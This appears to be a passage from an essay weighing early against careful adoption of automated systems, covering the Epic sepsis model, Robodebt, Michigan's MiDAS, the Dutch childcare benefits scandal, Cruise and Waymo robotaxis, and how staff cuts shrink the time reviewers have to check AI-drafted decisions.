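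The alert threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or swamp its nurses with alerts, so local tests still matter for the better version.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations, many of which may run several hospitals, were still using the first. Even the University of Michigan's hospital used the first version for live alerts until it installed the second in late 2024, perhaps with adjusted settings. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently side by side because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

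Replacing the software does not help the patients it missed. Wong and colleagues recorded deaths, but they did not design their study to show whether the model affected how many patients died, and they call for more research on that question. Epic's reputation suffered most, and the researchers who tested the model gained authority. Andrew Wong, a University of Michigan researcher, is the first author of both studies, and a hospital choosing a sepsis tool now has reason to look at his results before the supplier's.

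### Three systems that accused people of fraud

Three governments automated the search for people who had wrongly claimed benefits, and all three accused large numbers of innocent people. Two of the systems applied fixed rules and would not count as AI by most definitions. They are still relevant because their failures had more to do with how officials responded to evidence than with the kind of software.

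**Australia's Robodebt** looked for people who had earned more than they declared while receiving benefits. The software took a person's yearly pay from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment. The government demanded money back unless people could prove they hadn't earned it.

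Officials did not need to run the software to discover this fault. In November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an official at the department that ran the scheme had reservations the same year because the proposal was going forward without testing. On 20 February 2015 the minister let officials develop the proposal, and a cabinet committee approved it 33 days later, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry into the scheme, called it remarkable "how rushed its implementation was".

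*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the department did run a pilot, beginning in April 2015. It then expanded the scheme to more than 20,000 notices a week, compared with about 20,000 manual reviews a year before automation. By the end of 2016 critics were publicly calling the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful.

Gans's planner would have stopped there. The department paused in January 2017, the national Ombudsman investigated, and in April he concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office, and that a second official had misled colleagues preparing the proposal in 2015. The government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt in November 2019, after its top lawyer advised that parts of the method broke the law.

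Repayment has been slow. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million. Services Australia expects the lawyers to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, 13 years after the pilot (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The new settlement comes to roughly A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 claimants.

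Refunds cannot repair all the harm. The Deniliquin Pastoral Times reports that some people went without food or died by suicide, and that Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. Australia's attorney-general has called the scheme "illegal and immoral", according to Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. This badly damages the standing of a benefits office, which depends on people trusting it enough to report their income.

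Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it installed MiDAS, a system that compared workers' claims with employers' records, sometimes spreading earnings evenly over a quarter, and issued fraud accusations when the figures did not match. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. A state review finished in 2017 found that about 85 percent of the roughly 40,000 accusations issued by the software alone were wrong.

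Staff had taken some part in another 22,600 or so accusations, and 44 percent of those were wrong too. The error rate was half as high with human involvement, though staff may have handled different kinds of case. Even so, an agency that makes wrong accusations this often is not checking them properly.

Michigan repaid about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million in a settlement. Some claimants had gone bankrupt in the meantime. The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in 2015, a year before Australia expanded Robodebt. An Australian official who had looked abroad would have found a closely relevant warning in Michigan, because both systems spread people's earnings evenly over time.

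The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. A civil servant reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores.

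The model was only part of the problem. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment over small errors, such as a missing document, and the courts agreed with them until 2019. A test for bias would have caught the use of nationality but would have left that harsh rule in place.

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It has offered each affected family at least €30,000, but some had lost homes and marriages by then. Authorities had also taken more than 1,000 children of affected parents into care, though it is unclear how many of those cases the accusations caused.

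In all three countries, officials could have found the main faults by reading the law or checking a few hundred accusations by hand. Haste played some part in Australia, but starting later would have helped only if officials had used the time to check. The three systems ran for two to seven years, so slow correction did much more damage than early adoption.

### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving taxis are the closest test of whether a company can start early and stay careful. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, before Cruise, which General Motors controlled. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, in a limited area with wide roads and good weather, before taking on harder cities. Cruise started paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and planned to expand to many cities within a couple of years.

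On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise had not made clear to regulators that its car had dragged her. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

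General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. A human driver had started the crash that left a pedestrian seriously injured, and Cruise might have survived it if the company had been open about what happened next. Cruise never regained permission to carry passengers without a driver in California.

Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, when it raised $16 billion. Its own research, covering 127 million driverless miles, found about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo benefits from a favorable figure, but it publishes the underlying crash data, so outside researchers can check it.

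Waymo's later record supports Gans as well. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases, some after a first attempt at a fix. The fault became public only after the cars had driven more than 100 million miles, so a small pilot probably would not have found it. Waymo could correct every car with an update, so the fault was much easier to reverse than a fraud accusation.

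Waymo is good evidence for premise 5, because the company that started first was also the more careful one and now has far more influence over how cities regulate robotaxis. But its rich parent company let it spend more than a decade on tests. A county benefits office with a fixed budget and a deadline from its legislature has neither the money nor the time for that.

### When there are too few people to check

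Early adoption can weaken the checks meant to make it safe. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cutbacks had left government without the resources. He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back to staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

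Rojas would give the agents as few privileges as possible and let them run without a person only where an agency had a strong risk framework and watched its networks continuously. These are sensible security measures that could reveal that an agent had opened a file it should not have seen, but not that it had misread a farmer's application for disaster aid. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare a sample of the agent's decisions with the applications.

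This is one official's view, and others at the same event disagreed. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, wants to keep humans in the loop and compared handing responsibility to AI to giving a gun to a child. Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said staff propose more AI experiments than her team can support. Her team limits the number it takes on, which is a simple way to keep adoption from outpacing the people available to supervise it.

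The effect of staff cuts on human review is easy to underestimate because a reviewer still signs every decision. Suppose an office has ten reviewers who each work seven hours a day, and AI drafts 400 decisions a day. Each decision gets about ten minutes of review. If the office loses six reviewers, each decision gets about four minutes. If the AI then doubles its output, each gets about two, which may be too short to open the applicant's documents.

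More staff would not help if they cannot tell when the software is wrong. The Dutch reviewers had time to look at an application but no explanation of its score. Wong and colleagues found that hospital staff using the new sepsis model would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case in the following 12 hours. Nurses who have checked 20 false alarms in a row may well hurry through the next alert.

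The most serious difficulty for premise 5 is that the agencies with the strongest reason to automate have often just lost staff, which leaves them least able to check what the software does. Such an agency can still adopt AI early if it limits its use to what its reviewers can check. If four people can properly check 170 decisions a day, the agency could let AI draft 170 and process the rest as before, or use AI for work that needs less checking, such as sorting the post. Once several months of sample checks have shown which kinds of decision the AI gets right, the reviewers can spend less time on those and the agency can raise the limit.
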